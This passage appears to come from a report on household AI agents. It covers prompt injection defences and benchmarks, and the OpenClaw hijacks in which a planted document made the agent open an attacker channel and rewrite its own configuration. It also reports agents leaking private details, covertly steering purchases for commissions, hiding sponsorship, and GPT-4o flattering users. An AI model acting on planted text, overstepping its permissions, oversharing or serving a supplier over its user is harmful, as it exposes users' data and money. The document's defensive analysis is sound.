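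A model's resistance also depends on the setting it works in. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. An agent that books trains by clicking through web pages may therefore be far more exposed than a supplier's best figure suggests.

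Opus 5 seems to have narrowed this gap. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but if attacks succeeded in 2% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still find no successes about one time in fourteen.

### Marking and filtering outside text

The easiest defence is to put markers around everything a tool returns and tell the model never to obey anything between them. David C recommends marking because it makes attacks harder. But marking relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to fool, and in tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks beat it more than 95% of the time.

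A filter removes suspicious text before the model reads it. PIGuard, for example, scores each sentence and deletes those that look like planted instructions. It failed against the adaptive attacker because planted text doesn't have to look like an instruction. When the user has asked the agent to act on a document, false details in the document can be enough to mislead it. Blocking known phrases works even less well because an attacker can reword a text in endless ways, as David C notes.

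Filters also delete things the agent needs. In AgentDojo, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of tasks agents completed by a quarter to a half. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard reduced the completion rate from 89.5% to 54.4%, and the adaptive attack still succeeded 8.2% of the time. This is a poor tradeoff for a household agent, because a message from a pharmacy consists largely of requests, which a filter may wrongly treat as planted instructions.

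### Limiting what a misled agent can do

A builder can also assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and limit the harm when it is. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program tricked into using its special powers by someone who lacks them. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, it should have only the powers that person would have.

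Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's e-mail can't open the father's papers or pay anyone, because the daughter wouldn't let the stranger do either. The builder can have the e-mail read by a separate process that has no other tools and passes on only a date or a short answer. An agent that can't send mail can still leak data if it can open any web address, because it can put the data in the address.

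The rule limits the agent most on errands that combine sources. To arrange the medicines, the agent has to read the pharmacy's page, know the prescription and submit an order in the same job. It can still restrict where the data goes, for instance by sending the prescription only to the pharmacy the daughter chose.

Progent, a program that checks every tool call against a list of permissions, automates part of this by having a language model write the list for each request. According to its developers, it reduced attack success in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent-security tools, repeated the test with a small open model and a subset of the tasks, and found that Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to trick the model that writes the permissions succeeded no more often, in 2.6% of cases, possibly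 because disguising the planted text also made it less persuasive to the agent.

In this test, which no outside reviewer has checked, the protected agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack, compared with 45% without the protection, and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Ma and colleagues found that Progent lowered stronger models' task completion by at most 7 percentage points in AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended shopping, programming and everyday tasks, two models completed fewer than 7% of the tasks with Progent, compared with 47% and 37% without it. Permissions are hard to write in advance when nobody knows what an errand will require, and those are the errands for which people most want a servant.

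### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, goes further by keeping outside text away from the model that makes the plan. Suppose the daughter writes, "Find my father's discharge date in the hospital's message, and book a train that gets me there before him." CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. A planning model sees only her request. It writes a short program that finds the message, extracts the date, searches for trains and buys a ticket.
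2. A second model reads the message and returns the date. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks this against a set of rules, such as one that her father's papers may go only to people she has named.

A stranger's text can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never receives it. It can still corrupt a value. If someone forges a message from the hospital, the second model may return the wrong date and the agent will buy the wrong ticket, but the forger won't get the papers.

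In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It processed about 2.8 times as much text as the unprotected agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. Ma and colleagues, however, found that although CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences, it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Somebody has to write detailed rules for each set of tools. Ma and colleagues also report that when AgentDyn's developers tried CaMeL on their less predictable tasks, it completed none.

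CaMeL's developers also showed that CaMeL can leak information indirectly. An attacker may be able to infer a secret from whether the program takes a certain step or stops with an error, even if the program never sends the secret out. CaMeL also doesn't try to protect what the agent tells its user. If a web page gives a false dose for one of the father's medicines, the agent may repeat it in a summary without making any forbidden tool call.

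According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deepest difficulty is that many useful requests require the agent to act on outside text. In their example, an agent reads an e-mail and adds the meeting to the calendar if it contains an invitation. The daughter's agent has the same problem on Wednesday, when the hospital writes that the discharge has moved to Friday. If the agent can't change the plan based on the message, she ends up with a ticket for the wrong day, but if it can, a forged message could change the plan too. CaMeL handles this by asking her, which works only as long as such questions are rare.

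A newer design called ROPE uses a narrower check, blocking a tool call only if a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, comes from outside text and not from the user. Ma and colleagues report that with ROPE, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time on any kind of request in AgentDojo, and task completion fell by no more than 7 percentage points. Several of these researchers also developed ROPE, so the results need independent confirmation.

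### OpenClaw's record

OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose users inspired some of MyPCBench's errands, runs on the user's own computer and connects a language model of her choice to her mail, chats and files. In February 2026 the security firm Zenity Labs showed that an outsider could take control of it with a single document. The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad* describes the demonstration, in which an employee's agent followed instructions hidden in a document and set up a new chat channel that the attacker controlled. The attacker could then give the agent orders directly.

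The researchers then used this channel to change the file that defines how OpenClaw behaves, and scheduled a job that rewrote the file every two minutes. After that, deleting the chat channel would not have removed the attacker. The method worked with several models, including GPT-5.2. Zenity blamed OpenClaw's design, which relies mainly on the model to distinguish outside documents from the user's orders. A builder could have blocked this attack by preventing the agent from adding channels or editing its own configuration.

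Some of OpenClaw's flaws were ordinary software bugs. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) reports that a malicious website could guess the agent's password because OpenClaw didn't limit attempts from the user's own computer. The volunteers who maintain OpenClaw released a fix within a day. An earlier flaw let outsiders write to OpenClaw's log files, which the agent reads when it looks for faults, and this gave attackers another place to plant text. Infosecurity Magazine's *ClawJacked Bug Enables Covert AI Agent Hijacking* adds that researchers had found hundreds of malicious add-ons and more than 40,000 installations exposed to the internet.

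A public experiment went much better. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited anyone to e-mail his OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 messages, and the secrets never leaked. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of security instructions. The experiment cost him over $500 in model fees, and Google suspended the agent's mail account for three days.

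Irarrázaval says he now worries less about prompt injection, but he lists flaws in the experiment. The agent worked out after about 500 messages that it was probably part of a security exercise. At first it read messages in batches, so one obvious attack made it suspicious of the rest. He had told it not to reply, which made it harder for attackers to succeed and gave them almost nothing to learn from. A household agent that answers mail and expects most of it to be honest is an easier target.

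The choice of model mattered too. For Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), a reporter ran OpenClaw on a small Qwen3 model, gave it a throwaway mail account and fake files, and had it summarise new mail every five minutes. He then hijacked it by e-mail. Someone who runs a small model at home to keep her data private may therefore make the data easier to steal.

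### From one user to a million

Suppose an agent reads 6,000 outside texts a year, or about 16 a day. If one in 1,000 is hostile and 1% of attacks succeed, its user should expect

6,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.06 takeovers a year

or one in about 17 years. A supplier with a million such users should expect 60,000 a year. The share of hostile texts is an assumption, but the success rate is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic measured 1% against an attacker who adapted and combined several known techniques, and describes this as a meaningful risk. At Opus 5's 0.2% for a single attempt, a million users would still suffer 12,000 takeovers a year.

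A single user may reasonably accept this risk. If repairing the damage from a takeover took the daughter 100 hours, she would lose 6 hours a year on average, about as much time as her agent saves her on 24 errands like the train ticket. But some losses, such as the disclosure of her father's medical papers, can't be repaired, so she shouldn't count them in hours.

The supplier's position is worse than the average suggests. All its users have the same model, so a text that takes over one user's agent will probably work on many others, and the 60,000 takeovers could come in a single week. Attackers will also write more hostile texts as more people give agents access to their money. David C fears a repeat of the attacks on databases, which peaked around 2010, after most websites had come to depend on the vulnerable technology.

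### Whether it can be solved

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed the database flaw. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop it, and says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. Narisetty and colleagues quote a statement in which OpenAI likewise calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". They put their hope in checks outside the model, but stress that nobody has yet tested most of these against strong adaptive attackers.

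The newest models' low failure rates don't refute this view, because they are not guarantees. In July 2026, the month Opus 5 came out, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets ranged from Anthropic's browser agent to agents' stored memories.

Limits that the model can't change, such as a fixed list of payees, hold even when it follows planted instructions. The daughter can add another limit by using two agents with separate accounts. One reads her mail and the web, and can book refundable train tickets. The other has her father's papers and his pharmacy login, never opens mail from strangers, and takes instructions only from her. She then has to copy the new discharge date from one to the other herself, which takes a minute and gives her a chance to notice if the message looks wrong.

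## Keeping confidences and serving the user, not the supplier

An agent can give away the father's secrets without an attacker's help. Suppose the daughter asks it to tell her manager that she'll be away starting Thursday. The agent has just read the discharge papers and, trying to write a complete and helpful message, says that she'll be looking after her father following his stroke and adds the address where she'll be staying.

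Integrity in a servant that knows a family's secrets and spends its money includes discretion and loyalty as well as honest reporting. Discretion means passing on private information only where it belongs. Loyalty means doing what is best for the user even when the supplier would earn more from something else.

### What the agent may tell whom

The standard account of discretion is contextual integrity, proposed by Helen Nissenbaum in 2004, which holds that a disclosure is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone gave the information. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists five things to check against those norms: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. When the hospital tells the daughter which medicines her father takes so that she can look after him, all five fit. If her agent forwards the same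 list to her manager, the recipient and the terms are wrong.

A list of secret topics can't replace this judgement, because the pharmacist needs to know things that the railway doesn't.

| Recipient | What the agent may pass on | What it should keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | Her name, the train and the seat she needs | Why she is travelling, unless she claims a refund that requires a reason |
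| Employer | That she'll be away for family reasons, and until when | The diagnosis and the address, unless she agrees to send proof for special leave |
| Brother | When their father comes home and what help he needs | Anything their father has asked her not to share |

The brother is the hardest case because families differ in what they tell each other, and the discharge papers don't show what this father wants his son to know. The father's wishes count because the information is about him, even though the daughter is the agent's user. The agent should ask her before it first tells the brother anything medical, and store her answer with the date.

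### Tests of oversharing

Researchers have only recently begun to test discretion in AI agents that take actions. *PrivacyFlow* reports that AgentDAM, a 2025 test of web agents, put sensitive data in the task description and counted any use of it as a leak, whoever received it. That makes scoring easy, but whether sharing data breaks a confidence also depends on who receives it.

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, took the recipient into account. They gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office supplies list, along with the contents of a fictional user's calendar, messages, to-do list and other applications. Each request came with a list of items the message had to include and another of items it had to leave out. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of cases.

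| Agent | Included everything needed | Leaked something | Declined or avoided the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 leaked less partly because it left tasks undone. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed nearly every task but also leaked nearly every time, so a buyer who chose an agent by task success could end up with the one that leaks most.

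In a smaller trial, agents had to operate the applications themselves. Opus 4.7 leaked information in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message. In one, the user asked it to check her to-do list and send Nora, who wanted a status update, "a quick message with the remaining". It sent all 12 items, including the vet, the plumber and the dry-cleaner. The researchers counted this as a leak. The request could be read as asking for the whole list, but a good human assistant would probably still have left out the vet.

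Later models still overshare. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in imitation versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's agent software to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's. Over five runs of each task, Opus 5 leaked at least once on 46.0% of tasks. The figure would have been about 86% if its leaks had been independent from run to run, so it tends to leak on the same tasks each time. A user can therefore learn which messages to read before the agent sends them.

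Agents protect obviously sensitive information much better than other information. On average, the 12 agents leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time, booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. Health information was also among the better-protected kinds. So the daughter's agent is more likely to tell her manager where she is staying than what illness her father has. But a booking can also reveal an illness, for example if it is for a taxi to a cancer clinic.

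None of these percentages estimates how often agents leak in daily life, though they can still help rank agents. Goel and Gurevych searched for situations in which other agents leaked. Guo and colleagues rewrote requests to encourage leaks, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked.

### Whether helpful agents have to leak

In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) argue that current agents that are more useful also leak more. They had pairs of agents talk, each with about 147 facts about its user. The model that shared the most of what the task required, 45.6%, also leaked 4.7% of the facts it should have withheld. The model that leaked least, at 0.8%, shared only 24.5% of what was needed. Leaks rose by up to three times when a conversation lasted six turns instead of one. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of office agents,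 also found that models that passed on more of the necessary information tended to leak more.

But Sharma and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized open models, and Opus 4.7 was both useful and fairly discreet. Goel and Gurevych also got better results by telling three agents to write down who the recipient was, and what was appropriate for that person, before composing the message. Leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of the tasks the agents attempted, and the share of messages that included everything they needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%.

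A separate program that removed private details from finished drafts did much worse. It reduced leaks, but the share of complete messages fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the program had no information about the task and deleted details the recipient needed. A builder should therefore make the agent account for the recipient as it writes, and show the user any message to someone new.

### Phones, servers and cameras

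The supplier may also learn a great deal. If the language model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier receives every document the agent reads, and the daughter has to trust its promises about who can look at them and how long it keeps them. The supplier need never see her father's papers if the model runs on her own phone or computer.

Most capable agents run on servers because the largest models don't fit on a phone. Servers also let an agent work while the user's devices are off, which helps with week-long errands. Smaller models on the device are worse at long errands and may be easier to hijack. Local processing doesn't stop an agent from oversharing either, since a model on the daughter's phone can still send the diagnosis to her manager.

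The two can be combined, with a small model on her phone reading the hospital's message and sending the large one only what the errand requires. To find a train, the large model needs two stations and a latest arrival time, but no information about anyone's illness. This doesn't work when the task requires the papers themselves, as when she wants the agent to check them for contradictory instructions.

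A household robot's cameras collect far more than its chores require. A robot that changes the father's sheets may also film him getting dressed, a visiting nurse, the labels on his medicines and the letters on his table. The robot could process these images on board, but when a remote operator controls it, such as one of 1X's Experts, that person has to see the room, and 1X records the session.

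The daughter's permission isn't enough for this, because it is her father's bedroom. He should be able to choose the rooms and times, see when someone is watching and end the session himself. The nurse should know about the camera too. Putting the letters in a drawer beforehand helps, as it does before a cleaner comes, but the session, unlike a cleaner's visit, may be recorded.

### What can pull an agent away from its user

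A perfectly discreet agent may still serve somebody other than its user. Suppose the daughter allows up to $80 for a ticket. One website sells it for $60, and another sells it for $70 and pays the agent's supplier a $5 commission. The agent buys the $70 ticket and reports that it spent $10 less than her limit. She may well be pleased, because she never sees the $60 ticket. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the user pays less than her maximum and the agent has been helpful but disloyal.

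A deal with preferred partners can have the same effect without any commission on the sale. If the agent searches only the partners' shops, it can honestly pick the best offer it finds and still miss the best one available.

Advertising gives the supplier a reason to look for things to sell the user. In *Anthropic says Claude will stay ad-free, rejecting sponsored responses in AI chats*, Padmanabhan (2026) reports Anthropic's example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would ask about stress and habits, while one with advertising might also look for a chance to sell something. Anthropic competes with suppliers that sell advertising, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the incentive it describes is real.

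Trying to keep users engaged can distort service even if nobody is selling anything. A supplier that measures success by time spent in conversation will favour an agent that offers one more suggestion over one that books the train and ends the conversation. In a related case, rewarding GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings taught it to flatter users.

The user can rarely detect any of this from a single answer. She doesn't see the supplier's instructions, its contracts or the offers the agent left out, and a paid recommendation can be identical to an honest one. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that even advice to check reviews before buying could be a way to promote a review site. After years with James, Tina still relies on technicians to find out whether he favours particular sellers.

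### Experiments on steered choices

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how far an assistant can steer people. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured.

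| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot shows them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

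The detection score is the share of a participant's guesses that were right, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. The five language models in the study did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

People chose sponsored books mainly because the chatbot argued for them. The books' position alone made little difference, and labels didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. When the chatbot hid that it was promoting the books, only 14.6% of participants reported any bias.

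The stakes were low, though. More than 60% of participants in every group gave up their book when offered a dollar instead. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. The experiment shows how much control a persuasive assistant has over a choice, but not how much a real user would lose. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), a study of people's web browsing, found that brand mentions by assistants can also move people towards brands they hadn't shown interest in before.

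An agent can steer a user through the questions it asks, even if its recommendations are unbiased. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) shows this in a simulation where only the choice of questions is biased. Suppose a coach company with very comfortable seats pays the supplier. The agent asks the daughter how much she values comfort, but not whether she minds a longer journey. She answers truthfully, and the agent ranks the options fairly based on her answer. It recommends the coach, although she would have preferred the train.

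Users have some defence against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a request for a table, about thirty tokens long, defeated them in 12 models. A table makes it harder to hide a higher price behind a friendly description. It won't include an offer the agent never looked up, so for a large purchase the daughter should also ask an agent from another supplier, or check one price herself.

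### What suppliers promise in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for users in the United States on the free and cheapest paid plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that advertisements won't influence the answers and that conversations will stay private from advertisers, who receive only totals such as the number of clicks. OpenAI matches advertisements to the current conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to advertising, but keeps advertisements away from sensitive topics such as health.

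The business has grown quickly. It reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August, and the October expansion brought the total to 89 countries, according to The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model works out what the user wants over several turns of conversation and then runs auctions among advertisers.

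If OpenAI keeps its promise, its advertisements resemble the neutral placements in Salvi and colleagues' study more than the persuasive chatbot. Its newer Sponsored Agents may be closer to the chatbot. A user can click on an advertisement and start talking to a business-sponsored agent, according to CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads*. OpenAI labels these agents and keeps them separate from the original chat. But in the experiment a label did little to make the chatbot less persuasive, so users should treat a sponsored agent as a salesperson.

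Anthropic promised in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would have no influence on its answers. It plans to let Claude make purchases, but only if the user initiates any dealings with other firms. That condition doesn't settle whether Anthropic may take a commission. MacRumors' *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free* (2026) points out that Anthropic reserved the right to revisit the promise, as long as it explains why. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the company's stock market listing and large financial commitments could put the policy under pressure.

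### A legal duty of loyalty

People who hire a lawyer face a similar problem, since they can't judge most of the advice they pay for. The law therefore gives lawyers and trustees a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests ahead of their own. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that this duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI, so an assistant could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge.

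*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes placing the duty on developers. They would have to use their control over an assistant in the user's interest, and could not put engagement or revenue ahead of the user's welfare. Developers seem the right target because they obviously have interests of their own, whereas *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds only limited, though growing, evidence that agents pursue theirs. The duty would also cover hidden instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a shopping agent breaks its duty of loyalty if secret instructions make it withhold cheaper offers.

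A law for servant agents should forbid payments that depend on what the agent recommends or buys, unless the whole payment goes to the user. In some professions, an adviser can satisfy the duty by disclosing a conflict of interest and obtaining the client's consent, but that would be too weak here. In the book experiment, people knew about the sponsorship and more than half still chose what the chatbot was promoting.

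### Audits, ownership and subscriptions

A duty of loyalty does little good if nobody can prove a breach, but auditors can find patterns that users miss. Suppose an auditor runs 100 shopping sessions in which the supplier earns money from a fifth of the products. With an unbiased agent, about 20 sessions should end with one of those products, give or take 4. If the agent steers as strongly as the chatbot that hid its intentions, about 41 sessions will. The auditor could then be almost certain of the bias, even though few shoppers in the experiment noticed it.

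This only works if the auditor knows which sellers pay the supplier, so suppliers would have to show the auditor their contracts as well as their software. The audit must also cover the questions the agent asks and the shops it searches. It has to continue after the agent goes on sale, because the supplier can change the agent's instructions at any time.

A user can avoid some conflicts by running the agent software herself, as OpenClaw's users do, and paying a model company only for the text it processes. She can then read the instructions and choose which shops to search. But she can't see whether the model is biased toward certain brands, and she has to keep the software secure herself. Such an agent doesn't necessarily keep her information more private, either. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 leaked information more often in OpenClaw than in Anthropic's software, while GPT-6 Astra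 leaked it less often in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's.

Paying a subscription is easier. Under a flat fee, each extra conversation costs the supplier money, so it has less reason to prolong conversations. ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro each cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, and neither shows ads. The daughter would lose the same amount if a "free" agent made her overpay by $10 twice a month. But a subscription doesn't rule out commissions, and many people can't afford a subscription. OpenAI defends advertising by saying that it pays for wider access.

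Suppliers whose agents buy things will probably be more and more tempted to take commissions, even if they also charge a subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so $1 billion a year in advertising revenue is less than a dollar per user, though many of them see no advertisements. A 5% commission on $2,000 of annual purchases would bring in $100 from a single user. So a ban on commissions, enforceable by outsiders, seems more important than a ban on advertisements beside the chat.

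### When loyalty should be divided

Complete loyalty to one person can be bad for everyone else, as Tina found with her neighbour's butler. Gabriel and colleagues argue that an assistant should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, not only to its user's wishes.

Fiduciary duties already have such limits. A lawyer may not help a client commit fraud, and *AI Agents and the Law* accepts an exception to loyalty for acts that break the law. If the daughter wants more of her father's painkillers and tells the agent to say he has lost them, it should refuse to lie to the pharmacy. It also owes something to the father. If he gave it access to his pharmacy account so it could order his medicines, it shouldn't search the account for signs that he has been drinking, even if she asks out of concern.

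Refusals to do lawful things are harder to judge. Suppose the daughter wants to order from a cheaper pharmacy abroad, which is legal where she lives, and the agent declines. The supplier may be worried about unsafe medicines, or it may have a deal with a pharmacy at home. *AI Agents and the Law* treats a developer's own definition of harm as a possible breach of loyalty, but this goes too far if it means a supplier may never be more cautious than the law. A supplier can reasonably set limits if it publishes them, has the agent tell the user when one applies, and takes no money from anyone who benefits from them. The daughter can then place the order herself or use another agent, a choice she doesn't have if the agent steers her secretly.

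The agent can have duties to other people without having to report its user to them. After refusing to lie about the painkillers, it should keep the request to itself, much as a lawyer keeps most of what a client says confidential. Many legal systems let lawyers break that confidence to prevent death or serious injury, and an agent needs a similar exception. If the father writes at night that he can't breathe and doesn't want anyone to know, the agent should call an ambulance.

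## Acting for the user toward other people and firms

Most of the daughter's errands depend on other people and firms, who have to decide whether to deal with her agent. Suppose that before Thursday she also asks it to buy her father a shower chair online for at most $60 and to phone the pharmacy to ask whether his medicines are ready. The shop and the pharmacist need much the same things from the agent, but so far only the shop has a standard way to get them.

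| What the other side needs | Buying the chair | Phoning the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of who sent the agent | Her login, or a signed authorisation | Her father's name and date of birth, which anyone with his papers could give |
| Proof of what it may do | A signed spending limit, if the shop accepts one | No standard form |
| A reason to deal with it | A sale, though some shops refuse agents | Goodwill, since the pharmacist may hang up |
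| Payment | Card or digital wallet | None for a question |
| A way to settle disputes | Order record, returns, the card company | Written confirmation, if the agent asks for one |

### Proving who sent the agent and what it may spend

The simplest way to let an agent buy things is to give it the user's password and a stored card. But then the shop can't tell the agent from the user, or from a thief, and the agent can do anything the user's account allows. Since 2025, payment companies and AI suppliers have published protocols that use signed authorisations instead.

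A digital signature is a code that the user's phone computes from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from her phone and that nobody has changed the text since.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) calls a signed authorisation a mandate. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a linked payment mandate for the money. Each can be open, which records the user's limits, or closed, which records one particular purchase. The shower chair would work roughly like this:

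1. The daughter's phone shows her the limits: one shower chair, at most $60, delivered by Wednesday. She approves, and the phone signs an open mandate that also names the agent's own key.
2. The agent finds a chair for $48 and uses its key to sign a closed mandate for that chair at that price.
3. The shop checks both signatures and the limit before it accepts the order. The payment companies check the payment mandate.
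4. The agent stores the receipts.

If the shop later charges her $90, she has evidence that she never agreed to it. The bank benefits too. PayPal says that in an earlier version of AP2, the payment mandate showed the bank whether the user was present at the purchase. If a planted instruction takes over the agent, a shop that checks the mandate will refuse anything above $60.

A mandate proves only what the user wrote down, so a chair too wide for her shower can still satisfy it if she didn't specify a width. It also doesn't prove who made the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does that by adding a signature identifying the agent to each request it sends a website, according to *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a guide by the payments company Eco. A seller who sees a spending limit of $60 has little reason to offer the chair for $48, but Eco notes that the mandate's format lets the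 holder show each party only the details it needs.

It is hard to tell how much people use these protocols. Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained* reports that Google launched AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, but the number of partners doesn't show how many purchases people make through it. AP2 still lists real-time bank transfers as a future addition. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published their own purchase protocol the same month, so a shop may have to support several. The shopping agents in the best-known disputes use none of these protocols and work through the customer's ordinary account.

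### Sites that refuse agents

A valid mandate doesn't oblige a shop to give the agent access. The leading case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages as usual. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

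Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise such a product. Labelling the assistant's traffic would have let Amazon recognise and block it, but Perplexity declined to do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law.

In March 2026 a district judge barred the assistant Comet from Amazon. Search Engine Journal reported that she required Amazon's consent as well as the customer's, so a customer who shared her password did not give Comet the right to use it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order within days and vacated it on 4 August.

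*Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains the judges' reasoning. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person. The assistant is a tool, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the person who accesses Amazon is the user. The judges also worried that a broader reading could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

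The court stressed that it was not creating a general law for agents. Its decision depends on the request coming from the user's own device, but most capable agents run on the supplier's servers. If an agent contacts the shop from there, a court might decide that the supplier is accessing the site.

The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service, which can be very effective. According to Ropes & Gray, LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under hacking law but later won a breach-of-contract claim and $500,000 in damages.

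Amazon has since relied more on contract. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice saying that this violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". On 1 December a judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let the claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

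Amazon argues that an agent should identify itself to a shop and respect the shop's refusal, as a food delivery app should with a restaurant. It also says Meta's Muse appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's reply that Amazon wants to protect its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it.

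Amazon is right that agents should identify themselves. But if shops may refuse any agent that does, honest agents get blocked and suppliers have a reason to disguise theirs. A better rule would require agents to identify themselves and would bar large shops from refusing them without a specific security reason. Until such a rule exists, the daughter risks her account if she uses an agent on a site whose terms forbid it. She can have the agent find the chair and then place the order herself.

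### When an order binds the user

An order can bind the user even if no person on either side has seen it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which electronic agents can form a contract without anyone reviewing their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds.

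That condition is easily met when the agent buys a $48 chair within her limits. The hard case is when the agent ignores them and orders a $300 bath lift. If it used her login, the shop saw an ordinary order from a known customer and will expect payment. If it showed the shop a signed limit of $60, the shop should have refused the order. Courts have barely begun to deal with such cases. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* quotes the Ninth Circuit as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

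Singapore's highest court decided a related case, *Quoine v B2C2*, in 2020. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trader's program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The court held that the contracts were binding. Programs have no knowledge, so the majority asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found that he had not meant to exploit a mistake. This test works poorly for a language model, because nobody writes a rule for each purchase in advance.

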